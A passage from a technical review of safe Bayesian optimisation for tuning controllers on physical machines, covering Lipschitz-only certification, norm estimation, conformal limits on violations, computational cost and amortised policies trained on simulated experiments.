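In their review, Stenger and colleagues find that safe controller tuning most often uses a Matérn 3/2 kernel with short lengthscales. Wischnewski's group attributed safety violations to wrong hyperparameters, and Stenger and colleagues cite this as a reason many later studies kept the hyperparameters fixed. Fixed values can still be wrong, but the standard theorem doesn't cover refitting them during the run, because it assumes one kernel throughout.

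### Safety from a slope limit alone

Fiedler's group therefore removed the GP from the safety test. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), still uses a GP to choose among the certified inputs, but certifies them only with a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the noise. After a reading y at x, it adds every input x′ that satisfies

y − E − L d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The proof takes one line:

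f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ y − E − L d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The first inequality holds because the function cannot fall at a rate greater than L, and the second because the reading is at most E above the true value. So if the seed set is safe and L and E are correct, every certified input is certain to be safe, with no failure probability δ.

In the earlier fuel-injection example, with a ceiling of 18 megapascals, an exact reading of 15 certified speeds up to 150 revolutions per minute away. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.5 megapascals, that distance falls to 125. The user may prefer to set E to twice the noise limit, which reduces the distance to 100, because otherwise a safe setting with a true pressure of 17.8 could produce a reading of 18.3 and trigger an unnecessary emergency stop.

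The kernel, its hyperparameters and β now affect only how efficiently the algorithm searches, so the user can refit or tune them during the run without affecting safety. In the comparison on 100 functions, LoSBO with β = 2 had no violations, and only 0.018% of its runs never started. Its performance was 90.9%, better than Real-β-SafeOpt's with the correct norm. Setting β to 2 was too small for valid intervals on these functions, but in LoSBO this only made the search more optimistic.

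The test favored LoSBO in two ways. Fiedler's group calculated L from the true function, which no experimenter could do. The noise was also at most 0.01 in size, so subtracting E from each reading lowered it very little.

LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's guarantee that it will eventually explore everything within reach. SafeOpt's proof relies on using a narrow interval at an expander to certify that its neighbours are safe, but LoSBO doesn't use GP intervals to certify safety. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO can get stuck on some unusual functions, although they never saw this happen. Menn's group have since applied the approach to an automotive steering controller.

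### Is a slope limit easier to know than a norm?

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that a slope limit has a clear physical meaning. An engineer can derive one from physical laws or a detailed simulation, and control engineers have worked with such limits for decades. Stenger and colleagues suggest a sensitivity analysis or a simulation but note that finding a valid limit is not trivial.

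The main objection, from Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) in *PACSBO*, is that both the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit are usually unknown, and that the constant is difficult to estimate. Fiedler's group agree that taking measurements on the real machine does not solve this, because the measurements needed for the estimate would already have to be safe.

The safety function can also be extremely steep near the point where a system becomes unstable. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, describe a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a at every step. After 100,000 steps, a distance of 1 shrinks to almost zero if a = 0.9999, but grows to about 22,000 if a = 1.0001. They use the example to show why the RKHS norm can be large in unsafe regions, but it applies equally to the Lipschitz constant L. If the safety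 function depends on this distance, a valid L must be enormous, and the algorithm can then advance only in tiny steps.

Even so, L is the weaker assumption. Any function with a norm of at most B satisfies

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

For a squared exponential kernel with amplitude 1, the square root is at most d(x, x′)/ℓ, so B and the kernel give a valid Lipschitz constant, B/ℓ. But a Lipschitz constant does not determine the norm or even ensure that it is finite. Tokmak's group use this inequality in their algorithms to avoid needing a separate L.

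LoSBO also assumes a limit E on the noise. Normal noise has no upper limit, so E can only be a value that the noise rarely exceeds. If E is three standard deviations, each reading has a 0.13% chance of being too high by more than E, and the chance that this happens at least once in 100 readings is 13%. LoSBO's guarantee is then probabilistic rather than certain, although a reading that is too high leads to a violation only if the algorithm later queries an input it wrongly certified as safe.

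### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak's group kept the norm and tried to learn it during the run. The norm of the GP's posterior mean is easy to compute, but it tends to approach the true norm from below as data accumulate, so using it directly would be unsafe. In PACSBO, a neural network predicts the true norm from the norm of the mean and from how densely the readings cover the range. The algorithm then checks this prediction:

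1. It generates many random functions that agree with the readings, apart from noise, and computes their norms.
2. It takes the average norm and adds a margin for the limited number of functions, using Hoeffding's inequality.
3. It accepts the prediction if it is at least as large as the result. Otherwise it generates more functions and, if that does not help, multiplies the prediction by a safety factor.

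For a function with a true norm of 1, the smallest acceptable prediction was 5.71 with five readings, 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50. The estimate is therefore conservative at first and tightens with more data.

The new assumption is that the true norm does not exceed the average norm of all such random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail if the true norm is very large, there are few readings and the user has allowed only small coefficients for the random functions. Their theorem covers only the estimate of the norm, and they left proving the safety of the whole algorithm to future work. PACSBO completed 15 measurements without a failure on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor balances on the end of a rotating arm.

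The 2025 version includes a safety proof. It ranks the norms of 1,000 random functions instead of averaging them, and discards some of the largest, nearly 80 with the settings in the experiments. B is then the largest remaining norm or the neural network's prediction, whichever is higher. With 99% confidence over the draw of the random functions, this B is high enough with probability at least 90%. Combined with δ = 0.01, that guarantees a safe run with a probability of only about 89%.

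This proof assumes that the true function's norm and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues concede that the true distribution is inaccessible and that their random functions act as a prior. The user no longer has to guess B, but the rules for generating the random functions now determine the probability assigned to a narrow, unseen dip. The readings can't be used to check that probability, because a dip can lie between two of them without affecting either.

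In a test on 200 functions, the method underestimated the norm twice, well within the permitted rate. The test functions were sums of randomly placed kernel bumps, much like the functions used to make the estimate. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe queries with B = 1 and failed to find the optimum in the available time with B = 25, while the new method stayed safe and found it. The new method also stayed safe and improved performance in six simulated control tasks and in 30 iterations on the real pendulum.

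Part of the improvement comes from estimating separate norms in small regions around the measurements. A function can be smooth near the safe settings and very rough where the system becomes unstable, and the algorithm does not need to allow for roughness in places it will never query.

### Noise with heavy tails

The formula for β also assumes that extreme noise values are no more common than under a normal distribution. Network delays and radar readings often violate this assumption, and in many systems the noise depends on the setting. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (December 2025), Tokmak, Schön and Baumann instead assume a noise model that a computer can sample from. For each reading, the algorithm draws many noise values and uses the largest absolute value as a bound on the noise in that reading. With one function and the configuration used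 in their experiments, this takes 71 draws for the first reading and 158 for the hundredth.

The multiplier is then

β_t = B + √(m/λ) ‖e‖,

where e is the column of noise limits for all readings so far, ‖e‖ is its length, and m is a number below 1 that depends on the kernel matrix. Each limit may fail with a probability of up to 10% in their settings, so in a long run some readings will almost certainly exceed theirs. This does less harm than it seems to, because β depends on the combined size of the noise, and most readings lie well within their limits. A greater drawback is that β can grow roughly with the square root of the number of readings. The group do not prove in general that their algorithm finishes in finite time.

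In one experiment with heavy-tailed noise, the new method stayed safe while the standard intervals led to a violation. The comparison is weak evidence about heavy tails, because the standard method used R = 0.00001, although the noise scale in the middle of the range was 0.1. Setting R that far too low could cause violations with normal noise too. The new method still needs a known norm, and someone has to supply a realistic noise model.

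### Sampling whole functions

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* does not use the norm. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) treat the unknown function as a random sum of chosen building blocks. These may be kernel bumps or step-shaped functions, which allow sudden jumps that the usual kernels represent badly. The program draws many such functions, adjusts each to match the readings apart from noise, and uses the lowest and highest values at each input as the confidence bounds.

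The number of functions needed depends on the grid. For 1,000 inputs, the standard theory requires 21,338 functions for their band to contain the unknown function with a probability of 90%, at 99.9% confidence in the sample. A refined method needs fewer because only a few functions determine the bounds. In the example, 674 functions were enough, and 28 of them touched the edge of the band. The program generated 1,877 functions in total because it discarded earlier, smaller samples that were not enough.

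The central assumption is that, given the data, the true function comes from the same distribution as the samples, so the guarantee is an average over functions. Such a guarantee allows the result in Fiedler's experiment, where the norm bound of 2.5 looked acceptable on average but was dangerous for the worst function. The guarantee also applies to each iteration separately, so with a 10% risk at each of 20 iterations, the union bound gives no guarantee for the whole run. Nevertheless, a real Furuta pendulum completed 20 iterations with two safety constraints and no violations.

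One way to get a realistic distribution of functions is to learn the GP's prior from data on similar machines before the run begins. This approach, called meta-learning, replaces a guess about the kernel with evidence, but assumes that the new machine resembles the earlier ones. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, point out that the existing method of this kind has no formal safety guarantee. In the two-engine test described earlier, a learned prior also led to far more unsafe queries than an ordinary GP did.

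### Limiting the share of violations

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, has a safety guarantee that does not depend on the model being right. It uses online conformal prediction, which widens or narrows a model's error bars according to how often they have been wrong. The user chooses a number of queries T and the largest acceptable share α of unsafe ones. Unlike the per-query tolerance used so far, α limits the violations that actually occur during the run.

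*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* by Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026) sets out the update compactly. The algorithm keeps a running score A, which changes after each query by

η(e − α′),

where e is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, η sets the speed of adjustment, and α′ is slightly below α. The next multiplier is β = Φ⁻¹((1 + A)/2), with A treated as 0 if it is negative and as 1 if it is larger than 1.

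Suppose T = 100, α = 0.1, η = 1 and the score starts at 0. Then α′ is 8/99, or about 0.081. At first β is zero, so the algorithm accepts any input with a predicted safety value of at least zero. A violation on the first query raises the score to 0.92 and β to 1.75. If the second query is also unsafe, the score reaches 1.84 and β becomes infinite, so only the seed inputs remain in the safe set. After 11 safe queries of these inputs, the score falls below 1 and exploration resumes.

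Because of this retreat, a violation can happen only while the score is below 1, so the score never exceeds 1 + (1 − α′) = 1.92. After 100 queries, the score equals the number of violations minus 8.08 (100α′), so there can be at most 10 violations. This limit holds for any safety function, even if the kernel is completely wrong, as long as the seed inputs are safe and the safety readings are exact. With noisy readings, a more cautious version keeps the share of violations below α with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the user knows a limit on how often the noise makes a reading much too high.

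The guarantee suits experiments in which a failure wastes a sample or some time, so it does not suit the fuel-injection rig if a single burst pipe ends the experiment. The algorithm limits the number of violations but not their severity. A long safe period also pushes the score below zero, after which several violations in a row may occur before β rises. Without assumptions about the function, the algorithm could guarantee no violations only by staying in the seed set.

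In medicine, the threshold itself may be uncertain. A new treatment may have to be almost as good as standard care, but nobody can observe how the same patient would have responded to standard care at that moment. Avery and colleagues estimate a cautious upper limit for this unobserved outcome from earlier patients and compare the new treatment with that limit. They make α stricter to allow for the chance that the limit is too low. The method again assumes something about the data, namely that the earlier patients are comparable to the new ones. If the earlier data come from a hospital with younger patients, the program has to reweight them by age, and it can correct only for recorded differences.

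## What each query costs to compute

Before each query, the program updates one GP for f and one for every safety function, then searches for the best input it can certify as safe. The computing time is negligible on a rig where a measurement takes an hour. But a free-electron laser can return a reading in less than half a second, so choosing an input can easily take longer than measuring it. The figures below assume a computer that performs ten billion arithmetic operations per second, a realistic rate for a laptop.

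### Updating the model and refitting it

The slowest part of fitting a GP is the Cholesky decomposition of K + s²I, which takes about n³/3 operations for n readings. Every step of the hyperparameter search changes the kernel and requires a new decomposition. If the search takes 100 steps and there are two GPs, refitting takes 0.007 seconds with 100 readings, 6.7 seconds with 1,000 and almost two hours with 10,000. Each further safety function adds another GP to refit.

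Adding a reading is much cheaper if the hyperparameters stay fixed. Let F be the triangular matrix for the existing readings, so that FFᵀ = K + s²I. A new input x adds one row to F. The first n entries of this row are the solution b of

F b = c(x),

and the last entry is √(v + s² − bᵀb). Because F is triangular, solving for b takes only about n² operations. The program usually has b already, since it computed the variance at x as v − bᵀb when it checked whether x was safe. Adding 1,000 readings one at a time costs about as much in total as a single decomposition of the final matrix.

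Refitting the hyperparameters loses this saving, because a new lengthscale changes every off-diagonal entry of K and the program has to recompute F from scratch. Stenger and colleagues mention refitting only every ten iterations or so to save time. This removes about nine tenths of the refitting work, but the program then certifies several queries in a row with an outdated kernel. In the two-engine test described earlier, the coregionalization model stayed overconfident about safety until a refit after 100 queries. Fixing the hyperparameters for the whole run, as the standard safety theorem assumes, takes the least computation.

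### Searching for the best certified input

Once the model is up to date with n readings, predicting the mean at one candidate takes about n operations and predicting the variance takes about n². SafeOpt does this for every point on a grid. The table shows how the work grows with the number of dimensions, assuming 50 points per dimension, 100 readings and one GP.

| Dimensions | Candidates | Time for one round of predictions |
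|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.0025 seconds |
| 3 | 125,000 | 0.13 seconds |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 313 million | 5 minutes |
| 7 | 7.8 × 10¹¹ | 9 days |

A coarser grid is faster but can stop exploration. A million candidates in seven dimensions leave about seven points per dimension. Suppose each of the seven parameters has a range of 0.7 and a lengthscale of 0.05, like the quadcopter gains described earlier. Neighbouring grid points are then more than two lengthscales apart. In the running example, a reading of 2 certifies inputs only up to 0.95 lengthscales away, so the safe set could never reach the next grid point.

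Finding expanders takes even longer, because the program compares certified candidates with uncertified ones. If half the grid is certified, there are 1.6 million such pairs in two dimensions and 9.8 trillion in four. In the version without a Lipschitz constant, each pair takes about n operations even if the program stores its intermediate results, so checking them all in four dimensions would take 27 hours. Stopping at the first expander, as Berkenkamp and colleagues do, avoids most of this work, but the program still needs predictions for the whole grid.

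Without a grid, a numerical optimiser has to find the input that maximises the acquisition function. This function usually has many local peaks, because uncertainty is low near each reading and higher between readings. An optimiser that only climbs stops at the nearest peak, so Stenger and colleagues recommend starting from many points or using an evolutionary algorithm. The safe set has an irregular boundary and may consist of separate pieces, and a climbing search that starts in one piece cannot cross to another. Each new reading changes the peaks and the boundary. The previous answer is often a poor place to start the next search, because measuring there has removed most of the uncertainty.

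An imperfect search need not be unsafe, however. Checking one proposed input takes a single prediction, so the program can test the optimiser's answer before sending it to the machine, and repeat an input that is still certified if the answer fails. If the search merely misses the highest peak, the next measurement is less informative than it could have been. (When the query is a trajectory, even this one check needs the Monte Carlo sampling described earlier.)

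### Approximate models

Sparse GPs reduce the computation needed for the model itself. They summarise the n readings by the function's values at m chosen inputs, called inducing inputs, with m much smaller than n. Fitting then takes on the order of nm² operations instead of n³. With 5,000 readings and 200 inducing inputs, that is about 600 times fewer operations, ignoring constant factors. Li and colleagues mention several GP approximations, including some for data that arrive a little at a time.

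The details of the approximation affect safety. The simplest version, the subset of regressors, models q as a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the inducing inputs. Suppose there is one reading of 2 at x = 0, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and one inducing input at the same place. The model is then q(x) = w k(x, 0), where the weight w has a posterior mean of 1.98 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Away from x = 0, the predicted mean and standard deviation shrink by the same factor. The mean therefore stays about 20 standard deviations above the threshold everywhere, and a constraint on q certifies the whole range as safe. The exact GP certifies less than one lengthscale either side of x = 0.

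Better sparse approximations restore the missing variance, and in this example they reproduce the exact answer. With many readings, they can still smooth over details between the inducing inputs, such as a narrow dip at the edge of the safe set. SafeOpt's theorem applies to the exact posterior, so it does not cover these errors. A cautious compromise is to search with the sparse model and use the exact model only to certify the candidate it selects. This exact check takes about n² operations if the kernel is fixed.

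Another option is to keep only a fixed number of readings, as Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*. In their experience, the exact model becomes a limiting factor after a few thousand steps. Deleting readings makes the model more uncertain, which usually makes it more cautious, but it can also remove evidence that an input is unsafe. In the earlier two-reading example, a reading of −0.2 at 0.95 moved the right-hand boundary of the safe set from 0.95 back to 0.81. If the program deletes that reading, it certifies the same dangerous inputs again, so it should keep unsafe readings however old they are.

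### Swarms, lines and balls

Duivenvoorden and colleagues replaced SafeOpt's grid with particle swarms in 2017. A particle swarm is a group of candidate inputs that move through the range, each heading partly towards the best position it has found and partly towards the best position any of them has found. In the SafeOpt software library, users of this version supply only the bounds of each parameter and the number of particles per swarm. A swarm of 20 particles that each move 100 times needs 2,000 predictions in any number of dimensions, although it may need more particles to search a larger space well.

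*Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (2021) describes the swarm version of SafeOpt as a way to learn high-dimensional controllers. Fiedler and colleagues caution that it has only heuristic safety guarantees. It also changes SafeOpt's rule for choosing queries, and users have to adjust it for the swarm to perform well, as Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023) note in *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*.

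SafeLineBO, an algorithm from Kirschner's group, avoids the high-dimensional search by searching along one line at a time. It draws a line through the best input found so far, runs SafeOpt on that line to a chosen accuracy, then draws a new line through the new best input. The line can follow a random direction, a coordinate axis or an estimate of the steepest improvement. A line needs the same 50-point grid whether the machine has two parameters or 40, and all the readings still go into one GP. In a ten-dimensional test without safety constraints, the line methods took about a tenth as long per step as GP-UCB, which started its optimiser from 50 points each time.

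SafeOpt chooses every query, so each line search has SafeOpt's safety guarantee, under the same assumptions. But the algorithm can miss parts of the safe region that SafeOpt would reach. Suppose the region is U-shaped, with the best input so far at the tip of one arm and the true optimum at the tip of the other. A line across the gap crosses unsafe inputs. A search down the arm finds only worse inputs, so the next search starts from the same tip. SafeOpt on a full grid could follow the U to the other tip, because it also measures expanders.

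The search may also need many lines. For unconstrained search with random directions, Kirschner and colleagues prove that the error after K lines is at most of order K^(−2/(d−1)), not counting the error from inexact line searches. The dimension d counts only the directions in which the function varies. Halving this bound takes twice as many lines if d is 3 and about 23 times as many if d is 10. The error falls much faster near an optimum where the function is bowl-shaped.

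They tested the method on the Swiss Free Electron Laser, which accelerates electrons to produce short X-ray pulses and regularly has to be retuned by its operators. Experts selected between 5 and 40 parameters for the tests. The machine runs at 25 pulses per second and they averaged ten pulses per reading, so each reading took 0.4 seconds. They wanted the computation to take well under a second, which ruled out searching over all the parameters at once.

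After 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, the safe version had found a higher pulse energy than the previous expert setting while keeping the energy above its lower limit. Each step took about 1.5 seconds, so computing and changing the settings still took longer than measuring. The safety test was mild because the group could not use the electron-loss monitors at the time, so the constraint protected the quality of the beam for its users rather than the equipment. The group also reports one successful run with 40 parameters.

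In LoSBO, each reading certifies a ball around the measured input as safe. LoS-GP-UCB, by Fiedler and colleagues, searches each ball separately for the highest upper confidence bound and takes the best result. Each ball is a single piece with a regular boundary, and the program can search all the balls in parallel. With two starting points per ball, choosing the next query after 100 queries from one seed takes about 200 local searches.

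LoS-GP-UCB has the same safety guarantee as LoSBO, but it doesn't look for expanders, so it could get stuck at a local optimum as SAFE-UCB did. On 100 one-dimensional functions, it performed only slightly worse than LoSBO and better than SafeOpt with valid confidence bounds. Fiedler's group also ran it on functions with two, six and ten inputs, where they compared it only with random search.

Faster computation does not enlarge the region that the algorithm can certify as safe from each reading. In higher dimensions, a region of the same radius covers much less of the domain. A ball of radius 0.2 covers 13% of a unit square but less than a millionth of a ten-dimensional unit cube.

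### A faster expander search on a real machine

Zagorowska's group kept SafeOpt's definitions of expanders and of inputs that could be the best, but replaced the grid with two optimisation problems. The first finds the most uncertain input that could still be the best. The second looks for a pair: a certified input x and an uncertified input x′ that a good reading at x would certify. It maximises

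w(x) − ρ × shortfall(x′),

where w(x) is the width of the confidence interval at x. The shortfall is the amount by which x′ would still fail the safety test after the most favourable plausible reading at x, and ρ is a penalty weight. If the best pair still has a shortfall, the program concludes that there is no expander and uses the answer to the first problem.

They solve both problems by pattern search, which tries points on a small mesh around the current one and refines the mesh as it approaches a solution. To start the expander search at the boundary of the safe set, they sample points across the whole range, sort them into certified and uncertified, and pair each certified point with its nearest uncertified neighbour. In a simulation with three controller gains, this cut the time for an expander search from 10 seconds to at most 0.06, and the time for the whole run from 27 seconds to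 between 2 and 4.

The starting points also affected what the algorithm learned. The final safe set covered 31% of the range with 100 sampled points but 0.3% with 700, because the denser sample put the starting pairs very close to the seed. Both runs found practically the same controller, so the difference in coverage would matter mainly to an engineer who also wanted a map of the safe settings. One run with 300 random points failed, stopping after two iterations with a controller from the seed set.

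They then tuned four gains on an industrial positioning stage, where each measurement took 1.2 seconds. The error in the table is the average position error of the final controller over ten positions, in scaled units.

| Method | Queries | Total time | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with a grid | 50 | 253 minutes | 136.7 |
| SafeOpt without a grid | 100 | 37 minutes | 23.3 |
| GoOSE | 100 | 18 minutes | 31.7 |
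| Manufacturer's automatic tuner | – | 2 minutes | 52.6 |

Zagorowska and colleagues describe this as a nearly seven-fold saving in time, but they stopped the grid version after 50 queries, when a single iteration was taking 20 minutes. Per query, the new version was almost 14 times as fast. However, the grid version they describe tests every certified point as a possible expander. A program that stopped at the first expander, as Berkenkamp's does, would have been a stronger baseline.

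The expander search took most of the time in both versions of SafeOpt. GoOSE was faster because it rarely needs expanders, but its controller had a larger error. Zagorowska's group attribute SafeOpt's smaller error to its wider exploration. Even without the grid, the 100 measurements took only 2 of the 37 minutes, so the stage was idle for most of the session while the program ran.

### When the cost matters

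SafeOpt without a grid needed about 22 seconds per query on the positioning stage. If each experiment took an hour, this would add 0.6% to the total time, so a faster algorithm would save little. Choosing better queries would save more if it avoided one experiment in 100. Stenger's group accordingly recommend Bayesian optimisation mainly where each evaluation takes a lot of time or other resources.

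They also reviewed 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation to tune controllers or robots on real hardware, not all of them with safety constraints. The vast majority tuned fewer than ten parameters, whereas simulation studies of high-dimensional methods typically tune more than 100. One reason is that engineers usually start from an established type of controller, which leaves only a few values to adjust. With a few parameters and perhaps 100 readings, fitting the GPs takes milliseconds. The slow step is searching for the next query, and a fine grid already becomes impractical at four or five parameters.

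A system that needs a new query every second can run out of time once it has collected hundreds of readings. With 500 readings and two GPs, a search over 10,000 candidates takes half a second. Refitting the hyperparameters in 100 steps adds 0.8 seconds, which brings the total to 1.3 seconds. The user then has to refit less often or search less thoroughly. It is better to cut the search first, because a less thorough search wastes some measurements, while an outdated lengthscale can lead the algorithm to certify unsafe inputs as safe.

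## Replacing the online computation with a pretrained policy

Another way to save time between measurements is to do the computing before the experiment starts. Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *Deep Adaptive Design* (DAD) for experiments such as opinion surveys, where participants won't wait long for the next question. They train a neural network on simulated experiments to map the answers so far to the next question. In the live survey, the network produces each question in a single pass that takes milliseconds. Researchers call this amortisation, because many later experiments reuse the result of one long computation, and they call the trained network an amortised policy.

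DAD needs a formula for the system in which only some parameters are unknown, and such a formula is rarely available for an engine. *Amortized Active Learning for Nonparametric Functions* (Li, Toussaint and colleagues, 2024) replaces the formula with random functions drawn from a GP, but does not include safety constraints. *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition* (Li and colleagues) adds a safety function.

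### Training on simulated experiments

Each training step simulates 50 short experiments, each with its own task function f and safety function q:

1. The program draws kernel settings at random, then draws f and q from the corresponding GPs.
2. It takes a few initial readings in a region where q is probably safe.
3. It picks a random number of queries, up to a maximum T.
4. The network receives the readings so far and the number of queries left, and returns an input x. The program computes noisy readings of f and q at x, adds them to the data and repeats this step until the queries run out.
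5. The program scores all the runs and adjusts the network's weights to raise the average score.

After 10,000 steps the network has been through half a million simulated runs, and no real machine has been at risk.

The fourth step is awkward because the program can't compute the function values in advance, as each query depends on the readings before it. Drawing every new value from a GP conditioned on all the earlier ones would be slow. Li's group instead approximate each random function by a sum of 100 cosine waves, known as Fourier features:

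f(x) = Σ_i w_i √(2/100) cos(a_iᵀx + b_i).

The weights w_i are normal with variance v, the kernel's amplitude, and the phases b_i are uniform between 0 and 2π. The frequencies a_i are normal with standard deviation 1/ℓ_d in dimension d, so short lengthscales give high-frequency waves. Once the program has drawn these numbers, it can evaluate the function anywhere, in time that does not grow with the number of readings. The sum is also easy to differentiate, so the program can compute how a small change in the network's weights would alter every query in a run, and through them the score.

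The network is small, with around 300,000 parameters. It encodes the readings of f, the readings of q and the number of remaining queries separately, then combines the encodings. It sums the encoded readings, so their order doesn't matter, as in a GP. The last layer keeps the proposed input within the allowed range.

### A score in place of a constraint

The usual loop maximises an acquisition function a(x) subject to a pass-or-fail safety test. Training by gradients needs a smoother signal that indicates how to improve a failing query. Let u(x) be the probability that a reading at x is unsafe, given the readings so far. Li and colleagues derive their score in four steps.

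1. The constraint u(x) ≤ α is the same as log u(x) ≤ log α.
2. The Lagrangian form moves the constraint into the objective: a(x) − λ(log u(x) − log α). The multiplier λ sets the price of a higher risk.
3. They fix λ at 1 and drop log α, which does not depend on x. This leaves a(x) − log u(x).
4. The tolerance has now disappeared, and the score keeps rising as u(x) approaches zero. They bring α back by writing

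a(x) − log max(α, u(x)).

Here a(x) is −log p(y), where y is the simulated reading and p is its probability density given the earlier readings. Its average over y is the entropy from the usual rule. The score for a run is the sum of its queries' scores divided by the number of readings, including the initial ones. The program computes p and u with exact GPs, using the kernel settings drawn in the first step, so GPs are used in training but not in the live experiment.

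Li's group chose to fix λ at 1, which they justify by reading the two logarithms as a single joint likelihood. A standard Lagrangian method would adjust λ to the problem so that the solution satisfies the constraint, whereas a fixed λ does not guarantee this.

Three invented candidates show the effect at α = 0.05:

| Candidate | a(x) | Probability unsafe | Score without α | Score with α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
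| A | 1.0 | 0.04 | 4.22 | 4.00 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.001 | 7.71 | 3.80 |
| C | 1.8 | 0.10 | 4.10 | 4.10 |

B is 40 times less likely to be unsafe than A, so without α it would rank well above A despite being less informative. Both risks are below the tolerance, so with α both get the same safety term, −log 0.05 = 3.00, and A ranks higher because it is more informative.

The safety term is a penalty rather than a hard constraint. C has twice the permitted risk, so the conventional constraint would exclude it however informative it was. Here C loses only log 2 = 0.69 relative to A, and its higher a(x) makes up for the loss.

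The exchange rate is easier to see in standard deviations. If a(x) is the entropy, it equals the logarithm of the reading's standard deviation plus a constant, so the score ranks inputs by

standard deviation / max(α, u(x)).

An input with twice the permitted risk needs twice the standard deviation to score as high as one at the permitted risk, and an input certain to be unsafe needs 20 times as much. Differences in standard deviation can outweigh even this penalty, because at the lowest noise level used in training, an input far from all data has about 70 times the standard deviation of one already measured.

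Li and colleagues also tried adding the logarithm of the probability of being safe, which is equivalent to multiplying the standard deviation by that probability. Gelbart's method for cookie recipes multiplies the expected improvement in a similar way. An input with a 50% risk of being unsafe is penalized by a factor of only 2, compared with 10 under the main score. Policies trained this way explored more but were less safe on average.

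Setting α to zero has the opposite effect, because the safety term can then reach 11.5 instead of 3.0 and outweighs the exploration term. A small constant added for numerical stability sets the 11.5 limit. In tests with two inputs, policies trained with α = 0 chose safer queries but produced worse models. Because α is part of the training, an engineer who wants a different tolerance has to train a new network, whereas with the usual loop they can change it between queries.

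The score also works without a network. When Li's group used the score as the acquisition function in an ordinary GP loop, the results did not clearly differ from those of the constrained entropy rule. An unconstrained score should be easier to optimise, but the test does not show by how much because the group searched a finite list of candidates in both cases.

### The remaining budget and the safe centre

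Foster and colleagues illustrate why the number of queries matters with the problem of cutting an interval into pieces as equal as possible. A method that plans one cut at a time puts the first at 1/2 and the second at 1/4 or 3/4. The best positions for two cuts are 1/3 and 2/3, so the right first cut depends on how many will follow.

The entropy rule optimizes only the next query. Li's training scores whole runs, so the network can learn to spread its queries out, but a plan for 40 queries may be poor if the experiment stops after 10. The network therefore receives the number of queries left as an input, and the simulated runs vary in length. This allows one network to cover every budget up to T, whereas DAD needs a separate network for each budget.

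The network also relies on the assumption that safe inputs are most likely near the middle of the input range. In training, the prior mean of q is a smooth hill, about 1.2 high in the middle and usually negative towards the edges. Its width and orientation vary, so the region where it is positive covers between about 10% and all of the range. The random part of q, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, makes the boundary of the safe region irregular. The initial readings come from a central box that spans 0.4 to 0.6 in every dimension.

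An engineer therefore has to choose the input ranges so that the known safe settings fall in the middle. With seven inputs, the central box is about 1/78,000 of the space. Li's group also started every safe test from this box, so their results don't cover seeds near a corner.

The network is also trained on functions with lengthscales of at least 0.2 of the input range, with an average of 0.3. Berkenkamp's group used a lengthscale of 0.07 of the range for their quadcopter gains, which is shorter than any in that training. If readings vary faster than expected, a GP's lengthscale can be refitted, whereas the trained network still relies on what it learned from smoother functions. Li and colleagues could retrain it with shorter lengthscales.

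A third assumption is that f has mean zero and variance one over the whole range, and that q has a similar scale. For the test functions, Li's group worked out the scaling from noise-free values across the range. An experimenter with a new machine would have to guess the scaling from the seed data or from experience.

### Accuracy and speed without constraints

Li and colleagues first tested a version of the policy without safety constraints, comparing it with the usual GP loop, DAD and ALINE (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025). ALINE is a transformer that both proposes the next query and predicts the function, so it doesn't need a GP even for the final model. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each query that raises the probability ALINE's predictions give to the true values.

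The table gives the average prediction error over five repetitions. The first two tests have one input and the others have two.

| Test | Queries | Li's policy | GP loop | ALINE | DAD | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine function | 20 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Airline passengers | 20 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Branin function | 30 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
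| Booster aerodynamics | 30 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

The policy was about as accurate as the GP loop on all four, and the two also tied at 0.62 on a five-input airfoil dataset, where random queries gave 0.79. DAD did badly on most of the tests, but it was designed for systems with a known formula.

The policy did less well with smaller budgets. After 10 queries on the sine function, its error was 0.64, compared with 0.54 for the GP loop and 0.51 for random queries. After 20 queries on the booster data, the errors were 0.23, 0.18 and 0.20, respectively. One network can handle short runs because it takes the budget as an input, but it is not efficient on all of them.

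The policy chose 20 queries in less than 0.3 seconds on a computer without a graphics card. A GP whose kernel settings come from a pretrained network (Li's group call this an amortised GP) took up to 3 seconds, and an ordinary GP took up to 50 seconds.

A sparse GP with 15 inducing inputs was even slower, taking up to 120 seconds. The full matrix had only a few dozen rows, so the sparse model saved little time per fitting step, and it needed more steps.

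Unlike Li's policy, ALINE lets the user change its learning target during deployment. In a perception experiment, for example, it can focus on how faint a stimulus a person can detect, or on how often the person makes mistakes on easy ones. But it has no safety constraint, and it chooses from a fixed list of candidates, so each query takes longer as the list grows, whereas Li's network outputs an input directly. Removing unsafe candidates would require updating a safety model after every reading, which is the computation that amortisation is supposed to avoid.

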